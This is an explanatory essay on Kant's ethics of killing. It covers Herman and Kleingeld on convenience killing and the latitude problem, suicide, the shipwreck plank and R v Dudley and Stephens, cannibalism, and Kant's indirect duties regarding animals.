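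1. We can conceive of a world in which everyone acts on the maxim of convenience killing. It would be violent and thinly populated, and Herman remarks that Thomas Hobbes described it in some detail.
2. We cannot rationally will this world. Anyone who wills anything must also will the conditions of their continued agency, and so must will that others treat their existence as a limit on what they may do.
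3. The maxim therefore produces only a contradiction in the will, like the maxim of never helping others.
4. Kant connects contradictions in the will with imperfect duties, which leave us some latitude.
5. In the case of helping, this latitude means that although we may not have a policy of never helping, we may sometimes not help.
6. By the same reasoning, although we may not have a policy of killing for convenience, we may sometimes kill for convenience.

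Herman presents the conclusion as a difficulty for Kant and does not accept it herself. Most commentators agree that the difficulty is serious, and Henry Allison thinks it is enough to undermine the universal law formula. Kleingeld calls it the Latitude Problem.

### Kleingeld's solution

Kleingeld grants for the sake of argument that convenience killing involves no contradiction in conception and fails only at the second stage, but she denies that this ever permits anyone to kill. Kant's formula requires us to act *only* on maxims that we can will as universal laws. This requirement always holds, including for maxims that fail at the second stage. At 4:424, Kant says that acting on either kind of failing maxim conflicts with duty.

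This reply may seem too easy, since Kant certainly thinks we are sometimes permitted not to help. Kleingeld answers that "nonbeneficence", the usual word in this debate for not helping, can mean three things. She takes the distinctions from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:390), where Kant contrasts merit (+*a*) with a mere lack of moral worth (0) and with vice (−*a*). Even a score of 0 is not innocent, because we ought to have a positive one.

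| Meaning of "nonbeneficence" | Example | Moral status |
|---|---|---|
| Having a maxim of helping others but limiting it by another duty | A student who intends to help people but has to prepare for her medical exams | Permissible |
| Having adopted neither a maxim of helping nor a maxim of not helping | Someone who has never made other people's happiness one of his ends | Wrong, as a lack of virtue (0) |
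| Acting on a maxim of never helping | Someone who refuses to help as a matter of principle | Wrong, as a vice (−*a*) |

Kleingeld uses a brother and sister to illustrate the difference between the student and the person who refuses on principle. Immanuela has adopted a maxim of helping others. She spends a week in a remote place studying for her medical exams, to develop talents useful to society, and helps nobody during that time. But if she came across an injured hiker, she would stop studying and help. Her brother Vic is also studying medicine, but for the high income, and he has adopted maxims of never helping and of convenience killing. If an injured hiker knocked on his door, he would ignore her, and if the knocking began to annoy him, he would kill her to stop the noise.

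Neither of them helps anyone that week, but only Vic is acting on the maxim of never helping. Kleingeld argues that Herman confuses the two cases. Herman's claim that nonbeneficence fails the test is about people like Vic, while her claim that nonbeneficence is sometimes permissible is about people like Immanuela. We may sometimes refrain from acting on the maxim of *helping*, but it does not follow that we may sometimes act on the maxim of *never helping*, so it also does not follow that we may sometimes act on the maxim of convenience killing.

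We have latitude about when and how often to act on a maxim only if we have a duty to adopt it. Immanuela has such a maxim, so she can pause her charitable work while she studies, or postpone studying to help in a disaster. Vic has no such latitude, because he ought not to act on his maxims at all.

We could rebuild the problem if we found a good maxim that is related to convenience killing as helping is related to never helping. Kleingeld considers two candidates. The first is the maxim of furthering other people's convenience. We may sometimes have to set this aside for another duty, but doing so is never the same as killing someone to get what we want. The second is the maxim of not killing others to get what we want. If Immanuela were shipwrecked and spent the rest of her life alone on an island, she would have no reason to think about this maxim any more, but she still would not be killing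 anyone.

This is a convincing answer to Herman's argument. Step 6 does not follow, because the latitude in step 5 belongs to people who have adopted the opposite maxim.

### The occasional killer

Kleingeld's account of helping is more controversial. She holds that a person may pass up a chance to help only for the sake of another duty. She relies on Kant's statement that a wide duty permits us only to limit one maxim of duty by another, for instance love of our neighbour by love of our parents (6:390). Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, thinks that her view leaves us too little freedom, because there is nearly always somebody we could be helping. He reads Kant's statement as an example of doing less without abandoning the duty, rather than as the only excuse for doing less. He also points out that Kant says the duty to promote others' happiness has latitude for "doing more or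 less" (6:393).

Galvin also says there are more kinds of nonbeneficence than Kleingeld's three. For example, I might make it my maxim to help people, but not on every occasion and not when helping would be very burdensome.

Galvin does not use any of this to defend Herman's argument. He finds it fairly unobjectionable that we may never act on a maxim that produces a contradiction in the will. But his reason for thinking the maxim of limited helping passes raises a new problem. He argues that if everyone adopted it, I could not be certain of getting help when I needed it, but I would not thereby will that nobody help me. Willing something uncertain, he says, is quite different from willing a contradiction.

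Suppose a man resolves to kill for his own convenience only rarely, when he has a great deal to gain. If everyone adopted this maxim, he could not be certain of staying alive, but he would not be willing for anyone to kill him. By Galvin's reasoning, his maxim seems to pass. Forschler's man with the six dice is a similar case. Kleingeld has shown that we may never act on the maxim of killing *whenever* this is necessary to get what we want, but the occasional killer can say that his maxim is different.

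Kleingeld would probably say that he doesn't. In her view, anyone who kills a person to get what he wants is acting on the maxim of convenience killing. She also suspects that such people's real maxim is more general, perhaps simply to put their own interests above everyone else's, since they would just as readily injure or ruin anyone in their way. This is plausible if the man kills rarely only because murder is rarely worth the trouble, but less plausible if he gives real weight to other people's lives and thinks that a large enough gain can outweigh them.

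Herman's second step suggests a better answer. She says that I must will that others treat my existence as a *limit* on what they may do. People who would kill me for a large enough reward instead weigh my existence against what they would gain. The occasional killer cannot will that everyone treat him this way, even if the danger to him would be small. But this answer requires that a rational agent must will more than a good chance of staying alive, and it is not obvious why, since people accept small risks of death whenever they drive.

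The same issue affects Kleingeld's account of contradictions in the will. Walschots (2023), in *The Volition Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, notes that on her account some maxims fail because of their content, and asks which content makes them fail. One answer he offers is that willing such a maxim as a law contradicts something we necessarily will as rational beings. For murder, this could be the general ability to pursue our ends, which Kleingeld added to her account in 2023 and which requires being alive.

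This approach has the advantage of covering revenge and hatred. A law that everyone kill the people they hate would not defeat the avenger's revenge, but it would threaten his ability to pursue his other ends. The approach still has trouble with an avenger who has no other ends and is content to die once his enemy is dead. He resembles the man who would rather fail than accept help, but he is much more dangerous.

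### Is murder no worse than refusing to help?

Herman also worried that the test puts killing in the same category as not helping. Kleingeld replies that if both maxims fail at the second stage, killing belongs in that category, because both maxims are absolutely impermissible. She suggests that convenience killing violates an imperfect duty to promote the convenience of others, or perhaps their happiness.

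This seems to imply that murder is wrong because it fails to make the victim happy. Kleingeld denies that it does. An imperfect duty is a duty to adopt a maxim, so we blame the murderer for his heinous maxim, not for failing to do the victim a favour.

Vic does something wrong when he ignores the hiker, and something far worse when he kills her. Kleingeld need not say that the two acts are equally bad, since some absolutely impermissible acts are worse than others. But the test gives the same result for his maxim in killing her as for the maxim of never helping, and Kant's −*a* applies to both, so something else must explain why killing her is worse.

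It is even harder to explain why we may use force to stop Vic from killing the hiker. If he violates only a duty to promote other people's happiness, that is a duty of virtue, and nobody may enforce duties of virtue. Kleingeld could appeal to Kant's separate principle of outward freedom, since killing the hiker takes away her freedom, while ignoring her leaves her as free as she was. This is a good explanation and probably the one Kant would give, but it comes from his theory of justice rather than from the universal law test. Kleingeld has therefore answered Herman's argument but has not supplied the enforceable duty Korsgaard was looking for.

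Herman's own account, as Wilson describes it, distinguishes two kinds of violence. *Coercive* violence tries to control what another person wills, as when a robber puts a gun to someone's head. If everyone did this, nobody could rely on being able to act for their own reasons. Herman regards this as a contradiction in conception, so coercion violates a perfect duty, as deception does. *Non-coercive* violence, such as killing someone because she is in the way, stops a person from doing what she wills but doesn't control her will. Herman thinks this produces only a contradiction in the will and so violates an imperfect duty.

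Herman treats imperfect duties as more serious than most people do, to avoid making murder look trivial. She thinks they protect the conditions that human agency depends on. The duty not to kill is based on our vulnerability, and the duty to help is based on essential needs rather than on whatever people want.

Wilson has several objections. Holding a gun to someone's head seems importantly different from making a false promise, because it is violent. If perfect duties take priority over imperfect ones, then threatening to shoot someone is worse in kind than just shooting them, which is hard to believe. If they do not take priority, it is unclear what the distinction is for. Making the duty to help more serious also raises the question of whether we should feed the starving before we try to reduce violence. And if that duty covers only essential needs, small acts of kindness no longer have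 an obvious basis.

Wilson would reclassify all violence as a violation of perfect duties. He follows the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant objects to suicide because a person needs a working body to use any of his powers, including the power to govern himself by reason. Wilson argues that killing other people must be wrong for the same general reason. Perfect duties protect the basic conditions of rational agency, which he calls moral health, while imperfect duties help that agency to flourish, which he calls moral prosperity. Human agency needs a living body as much as it needs independence from other people's control, so there is no good reason to treat shooting someone as a lesser class of wrong than threatening to shoot them.

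This describes what is wrong with murder much more naturally than Korsgaard's appeal to unfairness does. But it does not make the duty enforceable. The duty not to kill oneself is a perfect duty of *virtue*, and Korsgaard points out that such duties, though perfect, are unenforceable. Wilson allows that duties to others may differ in scope from duties to oneself, so he could add that we may enforce the duty not to kill others, but his model does not explain why. He also says little in this paper about how universal killing produces a contradiction. He starts from the respect we owe to the conditions of rational agency, which is already close to the Formula of Humanity.

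### Four attempts at a stricter result

Other Kantians have tried to show more directly that convenience killing fails at the first stage, or that nobody could will it for everyone. Kleingeld discusses four of them.

Ted McNair argues that the maxim of killing to get what one wants could not be a universal and necessary law, because two people may both need to kill the same third person, and they cannot both succeed. Kleingeld replies that two people can kill a third together, and that if one of them kills the person first, the other no longer needs to kill anyone. McNair's argument would also forbid acts that aren't wrong, such as eating the last piece of cake when someone else wants it too.

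Onora O'Neill argues that victims cannot will the maxims of their killers, so not everyone can will the maxim of convenience killing. Kleingeld thinks Herman could reply that everyone can will it if they do not know who will kill whom. It is odd to defend a murder by asking the victim to forget that she is the victim, and O'Neill is right that the victim's refusal matters. But Kant's formula is about what the agent can will. O'Neill's argument, like Parfit's version of the test, depends on what other people can will, and it is not clear that Kant's formula does.

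Andrews Reath describes convenience killing as an attempt to incapacitate or eliminate someone else's agency. He argues that every agent has to presuppose his own autonomy, and that a universal law of eliminating agency would defeat this presupposition. But a killer may have no interest in his victim's agency, as in Kleingeld's example of someone in a coma whose body is in the way. She adds that autonomy appears in neither the maxim nor the universal law formula, so Reath's argument does not show that the formula can condemn murder on its own.

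Kleingeld makes the same complaint about Nyholm's *Revisiting Kant's universal law and humanity formulas* (2015). Nyholm argues that a world of convenience killing conflicts with preserving and fully realising the humanity in each person. Since Kant connects preserving humanity with strict duty, it follows that convenience killing is always wrong. Kleingeld accepts that Kant's theory as a whole can condemn murder in this way, but she points out that the idea of preserving humanity comes from a different formula.

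Nyholm has an answer to this, because he thinks the two formulas state the same law. If he is right, he hasn't borrowed anything. But murder is one of the main cases that make people doubt the formulas are equivalent, so we need an independent reason to believe they are before we use one to interpret the other.

### The wrong to the victim

It may be simpler to stop using the universal law formula to deal with murder. In *Kant's universal law formula revisited*, Nyholm observes with regret that Kantians are increasingly abandoning it for the Formula of Humanity. Korsgaard's discussion of Raskolnikov relies on that formula and on Kant's claim that everyone has an innate right to freedom. This right protects us against physical coercion. It includes a right not to be killed, because you are not free unless you can determine what other people may do with your body. The Formula of Humanity requires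 us to respect people's rights, and Raskolnikov violates the old woman's right in particular. This also explains why we may enforce the duty not to kill.

The phrase about using people "merely as means" is of limited help here, because some killings don't use the victim. Raskolnikov arguably uses the pawnbroker as a means if he robs her and spends the money on his own projects, but not if he kills her to stop her from doing harm. Korsgaard compares the second case to a driver in a hurry who runs over a man standing in the road. The man's death doesn't help the driver get anywhere, so the driver isn't using him as a means. The driver treats the man as though he were not an obstacle, and we need to know why the man should have counted as one.

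Korsgaard answers that treating a person as an end in herself means respecting her choices and promoting her interests. This involves more than not using her, but it doesn't mean preserving her at any cost, like a precious object. We value different things in different ways, and some of them, such as fireworks, we just enjoy while they last. Korsgaard thinks a person's happiness matters because it matters to her, and *she* matters, whereas utilitarians think people matter because happiness and misery matter and occur in people. On Korsgaard's view, the value of a person's life is therefore above all its value for that person, and what others might gain by ending it has no weight against this.

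Her account applies to the murders that caused the most trouble for the universal law test. An avenger's satisfaction counts no more against his enemy's life than a job or a good night's sleep would, and his willingness to die afterwards makes no difference. But the account does not yet explain why the woman at the beginning of this section may kill her attacker, whose life presumably has value for him too. A Kantian can say that he was violating her right to freedom and that she may use force to protect it.

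The student in Dostoevsky's novel says that the old woman "doesn't know what she is living for". Korsgaard suggests that he may be trying to deny that her life has any value for her, perhaps because he senses that his argument fails if it does. But it is not for him to decide whether her life has value for her.

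## What does the test say about suicide, killing to survive and eating human flesh?

Korsgaard believes that a person's life matters above all for that person, which raises the question of whether someone who no longer values his own life may end it. Kant says he may not. Suicide is the only kind of killing that Kant tests in the *Groundwork*.

### The argument from self-love

The despairing man in Kant's example, who can still reason about his duty, means to shorten his life out of self-love. Kant's argument against his maxim at 4:422 takes only a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs:

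1. Self-love is a feeling whose natural purpose is to further life.
2. If the maxim were a law of nature, this same feeling would destroy life whenever life promised more pain than pleasure.
3. A nature in which a feeling destroyed the thing it exists to further would contradict itself, and could not last as a system of nature.
4. The maxim therefore cannot be a universal law.

An online commentary, *About the Groundwork*, explains step 3 with Kant's assumption that nature as a whole preserves life. The man's maxim would make happiness a condition for continuing to live, and so put happiness above life.

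Step 3 is doubtful even for someone who accepts the rest. A feeling that preserved life in nearly all cases and ended it in a few would serve its purpose fairly well. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:44), Kant says instead that a nature in which people could end their lives at will would not be a lasting order. But the man's law applies only to people who expect more pain than pleasure, and the human race could survive under it as long as most people don't.

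Korsgaard makes a different objection, that nothing commits the man in despair to the purpose of self-love. The false promiser has to want promising to work, because he is about to use it. The man in despair does not intend to use his instinct for self-preservation, so he can consistently will a nature without the instinct or its purpose. Her own practical reading doesn't help Kant either, since the man wants release from misery and making his maxim a universal law would not prevent that release.

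Korsgaard rejects this derivation of the duty but not the duty itself. She thinks the duty depends on an end that we must never act against, and that we cannot learn which ends to have from a contradiction in conception.

### Heroes and hard cases

Kant's second argument, at 4:429, does start from such an end. He argues that a man who kills himself to escape a difficult situation uses his own person merely as a means to a tolerable condition. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:422–423), he adds that nobody can have the authority to free himself from all obligation, and that someone who destroys the subject of morality in his own person removes morality from the world, as far as he can.

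Edwards (2022) objects in *Kant On Suicide* that a hero's death removes a moral being from the world as surely as suicide does. In his lectures, Kant admires soldiers who fight to the death, calling them "victims of fate", and despises the soldier who runs away, even though that soldier survives and can still do his duty later.

Kant's lectures, which The Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant* reprints in part, suggest a reply. The intention to destroy oneself makes a death suicide, and the soldier intends only to defend his comrades. Kant even says that life "is not to be highly regarded for its own sake". This makes his position consistent, but it now rests almost entirely on the soldier's intention rather than on the claim about removing morality from the world.

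Kant knew that intention does not settle every case either. After condemning suicide in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he lists several questions and leaves them unanswered. Was the Roman hero Curtius a self-murderer when he went to certain death to save his country? Did Frederick the Great have a criminal intention if he went to war prepared to die rather than be ransomed at his country's expense? Did a man with rabies do wrong if he ended his life because he feared that in his madness he would harm others? Kant also asks whether smallpox inoculation is permissible, since it risks a person's life to preserve it.

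The man with rabies intends his own death, but he acts to protect others, so the argument about self-love does not apply to him. Commentators disagree about whether Kant's questions leave room for exceptions (discussed in Stellino 2020, *Immanuel Kant. The Moral Duty of Self-Preservation*). The questions show at least that Kant did not think the *Groundwork* argument had settled the matter.

### The man on the plank

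Kant is much firmer about people who kill others to save themselves. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:235–236), he considers a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank as the only way to survive. The other man is in equal danger and has done nothing to him, so this isn't self-defence. Some jurists held that necessity gives a person a right to do this, but Kant replies that no necessity can make a wrong lawful.

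But Kant also says that the state cannot punish the man, although his act is culpable. He reasons that the worst penalty the law can threaten is death, and the threat of a death sentence that may never come will not deter a man who is certain to drown now.

Kant uses deterrence here only to decide what the state can usefully threaten, not what is right, so the argument is not a lapse into the reasoning about consequences that he claims to avoid, although some commentators have read it that way. He gives the moral reason against killing to survive separately, in a footnote to his essay on theory and practice (8:300). I have a duty to stay alive only if I can do so without committing a crime, whereas my duty not to kill someone who has done me no harm is unconditional.

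Kant does not apply the universal law test to the case of the plank. The maxim would be "When I will die unless I kill an innocent person, I will kill that person to stay alive." We can conceive of a world in which everyone does this, and the law does not clearly defeat the killer's purpose. Each man would try to push the other off, and the stronger would keep the plank, as usually happens anyway.

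A contradiction in the will is no easier to find when the agent kills to survive. An agent who kills for convenience wills a law under which he could lose his life for someone else's comfort. A law permitting killing to survive would expose him to anyone who needed his death to stay alive, but it would also let him save himself in the same position. If every rational agent must will to stay alive, that is a reason to will this law as well as a reason to reject it.

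Kant himself finds a contradiction in the supposed right of necessity rather than in the maxim. If there were such a right, he says, the doctrine of right would conflict with itself. He presumably means that a right entitles me to use force against anyone who interferes with it. Each man would then be entitled to force the other off the plank, and neither would be entitled to resist. This is a good argument against a right to the plank, but a follower of Hobbes could accept it and still say that neither man does wrong by trying to survive. To answer him, Kant must show that the duty not to kill is unconditional, which the test has not established.

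### The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens

An English court faced a similar question in 1884. Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a sailor named Brooks and a boy of seventeen, Richard Parker, had been adrift in an open boat since their yacht sank. On about the twentieth day Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, who was already very weak. Brooks refused to take part, but all three men survived by eating Parker's body until a ship picked them up.

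The jury found the facts and left the judges to decide whether this was murder. According to the verdict, which Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, read out, there was "no appreciable chance of saving life" except by killing someone for the others to eat. The men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and he would probably have died before them, but there was no greater necessity for killing him than for killing one of the men.

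In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Coleridge gave the unanimous judgment of five judges that the killing was murder. He found that nearly all the legal authorities who spoke of necessity as a justification for killing meant self-defence. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale had written that a man who can escape an attacker only by killing a bystander ought to die himself. The main authority on the other side was Francis Bacon, who had given the example of a man pushing another off a plank and called it justifiable. Coleridge answered that if Bacon meant that anyone may save his own life by killing an innocent neighbour, this was not the law.

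Coleridge also gave moral reasons. He said that preserving one's life is generally a duty, but that the highest duty may be to sacrifice it, as a captain must for his crew. This is close to Kant's distinction between conditional and unconditional duties. He also asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The defence would have let those who stood to gain from a killing decide that it was necessary, and they had chosen the youngest and weakest person in the boat.

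This last argument is partly about consequences, because Coleridge feared that the principle would become an excuse for atrocious crimes. But it also shows a problem that the universal law test misses. If Dudley could act on his maxim, so could Parker, who needed to eat just as badly. A law that permits everyone in the boat to kill treats them equally in form, but in practice it lets whoever is strongest decide who dies.

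Drawing lots would have removed that unfairness. Dudley proposed it, but Brooks refused, and nobody asked Parker. A maxim of drawing lots when everyone agrees to it and would otherwise die passes the test easily, since it improves everyone's chances and nobody makes an exception for himself. Coleridge mentioned an American case in which the court had approved of a ballot, but he thought this a strange ground for a decision. Kant would probably object that nobody has the authority to stake his life in this way, although a man who did it to save the others would be in much the same position as Curtius.

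Kant and the court disagree about punishment. Kant's reason for not punishing the man on the plank applies a little less well to Dudley, whose death was probable rather than certain, since a ship might have come the next day. Still, a trial in England can hardly have seemed a serious threat by then. The judges convicted both men and left any mercy to the Queen. The death sentences were commuted to six months' imprisonment, according to LegalFly's *Case summary R v Dudley and Stephens 1884*. Oddly, Kant's theory leaves little room for such clemency. Mertens (2017), in *Emergencies and criminal law*, notes that Kant officially lets a sovereign pardon only wrongs done to himself, but makes an exception, as a case of necessity, when there are too many murderers to execute.

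### Eating someone who is already dead

The judges did not say whether it was wrong to eat Parker. Shahiefisally (2025) infers in *Fit for Consumption* that if Parker had died of hunger or thirst, the men could legally have eaten his body, because English law has no separate offence of cannibalism.

If they had waited, their maxim would have been to eat the body of someone who had already died when they would otherwise starve. This maxim could be a universal law, because everyone in the same situation could act on it and survive without relying on anyone else's restraint. It is also hard to see which essential purpose the law would defeat, because I do not need my body after my death. On Kleingeld's account, I necessarily will that means to my ends be available when I am in need. A law against ever eating the dead would be harder to reconcile with this than a law permitting it.

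Eating a corpse for pleasure seems to pass as well. If everyone who liked human flesh ate it when somebody died, they would still get their pleasure. The maxim would fail if the pleasure came from shocking other people, since nobody would be shocked if everyone did it. But that is the wrong reason to condemn the act, and it doesn't apply to someone who simply enjoys the taste.

Shahiefisally argues that the Formula of Humanity does no better than the universalisability test, though most people would expect it to. His reason is that the formula protects persons, and a corpse is a thing. For Kant, persons have a special status because of their capacity for morality. Sleeping people and infants share this capacity as members of a kind that has it, but death ends it. Kant also counts animals as things and allows people to eat them, so Shahiefisally concludes that Kant must allow people to eat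 corpses too.

At 6:295 Kant says that we can wrong the dead by damaging their reputation, which is awkward for this argument. Shahiefisally replies that Kant contradicts himself there, and that eating a man does not harm his good name anyway. The second reply is better. Kant also says there that when we consider a person's rights, we must leave aside whether he ceases to exist at death. If so, showing that a corpse is a thing is not enough. We also need to know whether eating it wrongs the person whose body it was, particularly if he had asked for a burial.

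Another view, proposed by the philosopher Michael Rosen, is that we owe it to ourselves to treat the dead with dignity. Philosophy Now's *Our Duty to the Dead* objects that a duty to oneself is not a duty to the dead. That is true, but eating a dead man could be wrong even if he had no claim against the eater. The harder problem for Rosen's proposal is to explain what the eater does to his own humanity without assuming that eating human flesh is degrading.

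J. Jeremy Wisnewski used the argument that corpses are not persons in *A Defense of Cannibalism* (2004), though Shahiefisally thinks he passed over the difficulties. Mathew Lu objected in 2013 that cannibalism violates a duty to respect the dead. Wisnewski later answered that some peoples have eaten their dead as a ritual, and that Lu's view would condemn them by European standards. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks eating a body is disrespectful in itself, but it doesn't justify eating corpses for the taste, since that doesn't honour anyone.

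### Killing and eating someone who consents

The third maxim is to kill and eat people for pleasure, with their consent. That consent removes the best objections based on universal law, even though this maxim should be the easiest to condemn. Korsgaard's security argument depends on the fear that others will kill me for what I have, but under this law I am safe as long as I refuse.

In Germany, Armin Meiwes killed and ate a man named Brandes, who had wanted him to, and Meiwes's lawyer relied on this consent in court. One court convicted Meiwes of manslaughter in 2004, and another convicted him of murder two years later. City Journal's *The Case for Cannibalism* considers the reply that Brandes must have been mad, which is circular if the only evidence of his madness is that he wanted to be eaten. The article treats the defence as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the idea that consent settles everything.

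Kant thinks that people are not free to dispose of themselves as they like, and he applies this to parts of the body too. He counts giving away or selling a tooth for transplantation as partial self-murder, and says that even selling one's hair is not entirely free from blame (6:423). He permits removing a diseased limb because it preserves life. Shahiefisally concludes that nobody may agree to be killed or mutilated for a cannibal's benefit, but that a cannibal may eat a leg that surgeons had to amputate, provided he has not contracted for it.

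Kant's only extended remark about cannibalism concerns sex. At 6:359–360 he says that carnal enjoyment is cannibalistic in principle, because each partner turns the other, or a part of the other, into a consumable thing. He adds that a contract for this would be contrary to law, though he thinks marriage changes the situation. King, in *Kant and the “Cannibalism” of Sex*, calls the claim bizarre and points out that Kant's examples cover only some possible effects of sex. The remark is hard to defend as an account of sex, but it shows that Kant thought eating people was wrong because it uses up a *person*. It therefore applies to Meiwes but not to the starving sailors who wait for a natural death.

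Brandes agreed to be killed, so a Kantian must still explain why the killer wronged him. Brandes may have violated a duty to himself, but other people may not enforce that duty. Shahiefisally says that his consent cannot count because he could not give it without treating himself as a mere means, but a person who is wrong to consent still consents. Kant has a better argument at 6:283, where he says that a contract to give up all one's freedom is void because the person who made it would no longer be someone who could owe anything. But a killer who lets his victim withdraw at any moment needs only permission, not a binding contract. A Kantian can still say that the killer must respect the man's rational nature as well as his wishes, and that destroying that nature for a meal does not respect it. This is a plausible reading of the Formula of Humanity, but it is demanding because the same view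 of the body forbids selling a tooth.

### A person is not something to eat

The American philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that arguments of this kind start in the wrong place. Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, observes that we do not eat our dead, even when they have died in car accidents and their flesh might be first class. We do not eat our amputated limbs either. Our unwillingness to kill people cannot explain this, because nobody would be killed. The distress that eating the dead would cause cannot explain it either, since people would be distressed only because of what it is to eat a dead person.

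Diamond explains that a person is not something to eat, and that this is part of our concept of a human being. We learn what human beings are partly by giving them names and funerals, and by eating with them and not eating them. We don't first discover what they are and then work out that we should not eat them. She compares cannibalism with Mr Gradgrind's habit, in Dickens's *Hard Times*, of calling a pupil "Girl number twenty". He fails to recognise what sort of being the girl is, which is different from depriving her of something she has an interest in, such as an inheritance. Diamond therefore says that "morally wrong" is a criticism in the wrong dimension, not one that is too weak.

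Shahiefisally's argument is a clear example of the reasoning Diamond opposes, since he lists the capacities that make someone a person, finds that a corpse has none of them, and groups it with the animals. *An Alternative to Moral Vegetarianism for Meat-Eaters* agrees with Diamond that no such capacity separates all human beings from all animals, but concludes that the wrongness of cannibalism has no satisfactory basis. Diamond would say that the wrongness never depended on a capacity. *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (2008) defends her on this point and argues that simply being human matters in moral thinking.

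One objection is that Diamond describes our customs without justifying them. As she points out, people in a slave society also learn what a slave is from the way they live. She answers that she is not yet trying to justify anything, and later adds that even slave owners partly recognise their slaves as human beings, a recognition they withhold by treating them as slaves. A slave owner might think a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves, but would think him mad for freeing his cows. Similarly, men who dance on their enemies' corpses do it because they know how people ought to treat a human body.

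Diamond can also accept Wisnewski's rituals, since she allows that people eat their dead in special ceremonies or in extreme need, and then with great reluctance. Kant's test can't take that reluctance into account, because a maxim includes only the circumstances, act and purpose. If these are the same for a sailor who eats his dead friend in horror and one who is glad of the meal, the test must treat them alike. If Diamond is right, the second sailor's mistake is to see the body as food, and he makes it before the test begins.

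## What did Kant say about killing and using animals?

Kant classes animals, like corpses, as things, yet he thinks that people do wrong when they treat animals cruelly. He argues for this from what it is to have a duty to someone, not from the universal law test. Broadie and Pybus (1974), in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, hold that the test could not have helped him, because the maxim of always treating animals as if they could not suffer produces no contradiction.

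### Things with which one can do as one likes

At *Groundwork* 4:428, Kant says that beings without reason, whose existence depends on nature and not on our will, have only relative worth, as means. He therefore calls them "things", in contrast to persons. In an essay published a year later on the conjectural beginning of human history (8:114), he imagines the first human being telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use, not for its own. Korsgaard points out that, in Kant's account, human beings realised at this same moment that they must treat one another as ends. In the *Anthropology* (7:127), Kant says we can do as we like with animals.

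According to Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, Kant accepted that animals feel pleasure and pain and that their lives can go well or badly. Unlike Descartes, he did not think they were machines. Kant also says that we can love a horse or a dog, or fear a beast of prey, but that we respect only persons (5:76).

We might expect a man who held these views to set no limits on what people do to animals, but Kant sets several.

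| Practice | Kant's view | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Killing animals | Permissible if quick and painless | *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:443 |
| Making animals work | Permissible within their strength | *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:443 |
| Agonising experiments | Abhorrent if done for mere speculation, when the end could be achieved without them | *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:443 |
| Killing for sport | Wrong | Lectures, 27:460 |
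| Old horses and dogs | We should be grateful for their service, as if they were members of the household | *Metaphysics of Morals* 6:443 |

The lectures survive only in students' notes, so their exact wording is less reliable than the published book's. They contain Kant's best-known example, a dog that has served its master faithfully and is now too old to be useful. In the passage that *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) reprints, Kant calls the dog's service "an analogue of merit", which the master must reward by looking after the dog until it dies. In Kant's view, a master who has the dog shot because it is no longer useful damages his own humanity but violates no duty to the dog. Kant also told his students approvingly that Leibniz, after examining a little worm, put it back on its leaf so that it would not be harmed.

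### The argument for indirect duties

The argument at 6:442–443 runs as follows:

1. To have a duty to someone is to be morally constrained by that being's will.
2. Only a person has a will that can constrain others in this way, and it must be a person we can meet in experience. (This rules out duties to God and to angels.)
3. The only such persons we know of are human beings. Animals have no will that can bind anyone or be bound by a duty, so we have no duties to them.
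4. Animals do suffer, however, and we share in the feeling of their suffering. Cruelty dulls this shared feeling, and so gradually uproots a natural predisposition that helps us to behave morally towards other people.
5. Each of us has a duty to himself, as a moral being, not to damage that predisposition.
6. Cruelty to animals therefore violates a duty to oneself.

Kant thinks that people who believe they owe something to an animal have mistaken a duty *with regard to* the animal for a duty *to* it. Broadie and Pybus illustrate the difference with a borrowed book. The borrower has a duty not to damage the book, but owes that duty to the lender. An *indirect duty* concerns animals in the same way, but we owe it to ourselves or to other people.

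Kant makes a similar argument about plants and minerals. Someone who wantonly destroys beautiful things in nature weakens his disposition to love things without wanting to use them, and that disposition also prepares people for morality. But Kant says that cruelty to animals is "far more intimately opposed" to a person's duty to himself, presumably because animals, unlike crystals, can suffer.

### Does it matter whether cruelty spreads?

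A cruder argument is that we should not torture animals because people who do so go on to harm other people. Kant also uses this argument in his lectures, where he refers to *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), William Hogarth's engravings about a boy who torments animals and becomes a murderer. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, considers this argument traditional and weak. If somebody proved that cruelty to animals had no effect on how we treat people, the argument would give us no reason to object to it. Baranzke points out that in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant discusses cruelty to animals under perfect duties to oneself, not under duties to others.

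Suppose a hermit who will never meet another human being tortures rabbits for fun. The cruder argument gives him no reason to stop, because there is no other person for him to harm. On Kant's published argument he still does wrong, because he is destroying his own capacity for sympathy.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick overlooked this difference. He objected that Kant would have to permit cruelty to animals by anyone who distinguished them from people clearly enough that the cruelty never extended to people. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, replies on Kant's behalf that such a person would still violate a duty to himself by failing to cultivate empathy.

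This is a fair reply to Nozick, but the argument still depends on the psychological claim that cruelty dulls the cruel person's sympathy. Birch regards this as the deepest problem with Kant's view. People incapable of empathy have none to lose, so they apparently violate no duty when they torture a dog. Allen Wood raised a related difficulty, which Timmermann (2005) quotes in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*. If torturing animals happened to make us kinder to people, Kant's argument would seem to give us a duty to torture puppies and kittens.

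Timmermann thinks Kant is right about what people are like, and Cholbi cites research in which cruelty to animals in childhood predicted later violence. The research gives Kant's claim some support, but a violent home might produce both the cruelty and the later violence. The research also bears more directly on the cruder argument than on the one Kant published.

Broadie and Pybus think the argument fails if it relies on psychology at all, because for Kant a duty must follow from the nature of rational beings, not from contingent facts about humans. This seems too strict, because Kant's duty to help others also relies on a fact about humans, that we have limited powers and may need help. But all humans are limited in this way, whereas empathy varies a great deal between people, and some have hardly any.

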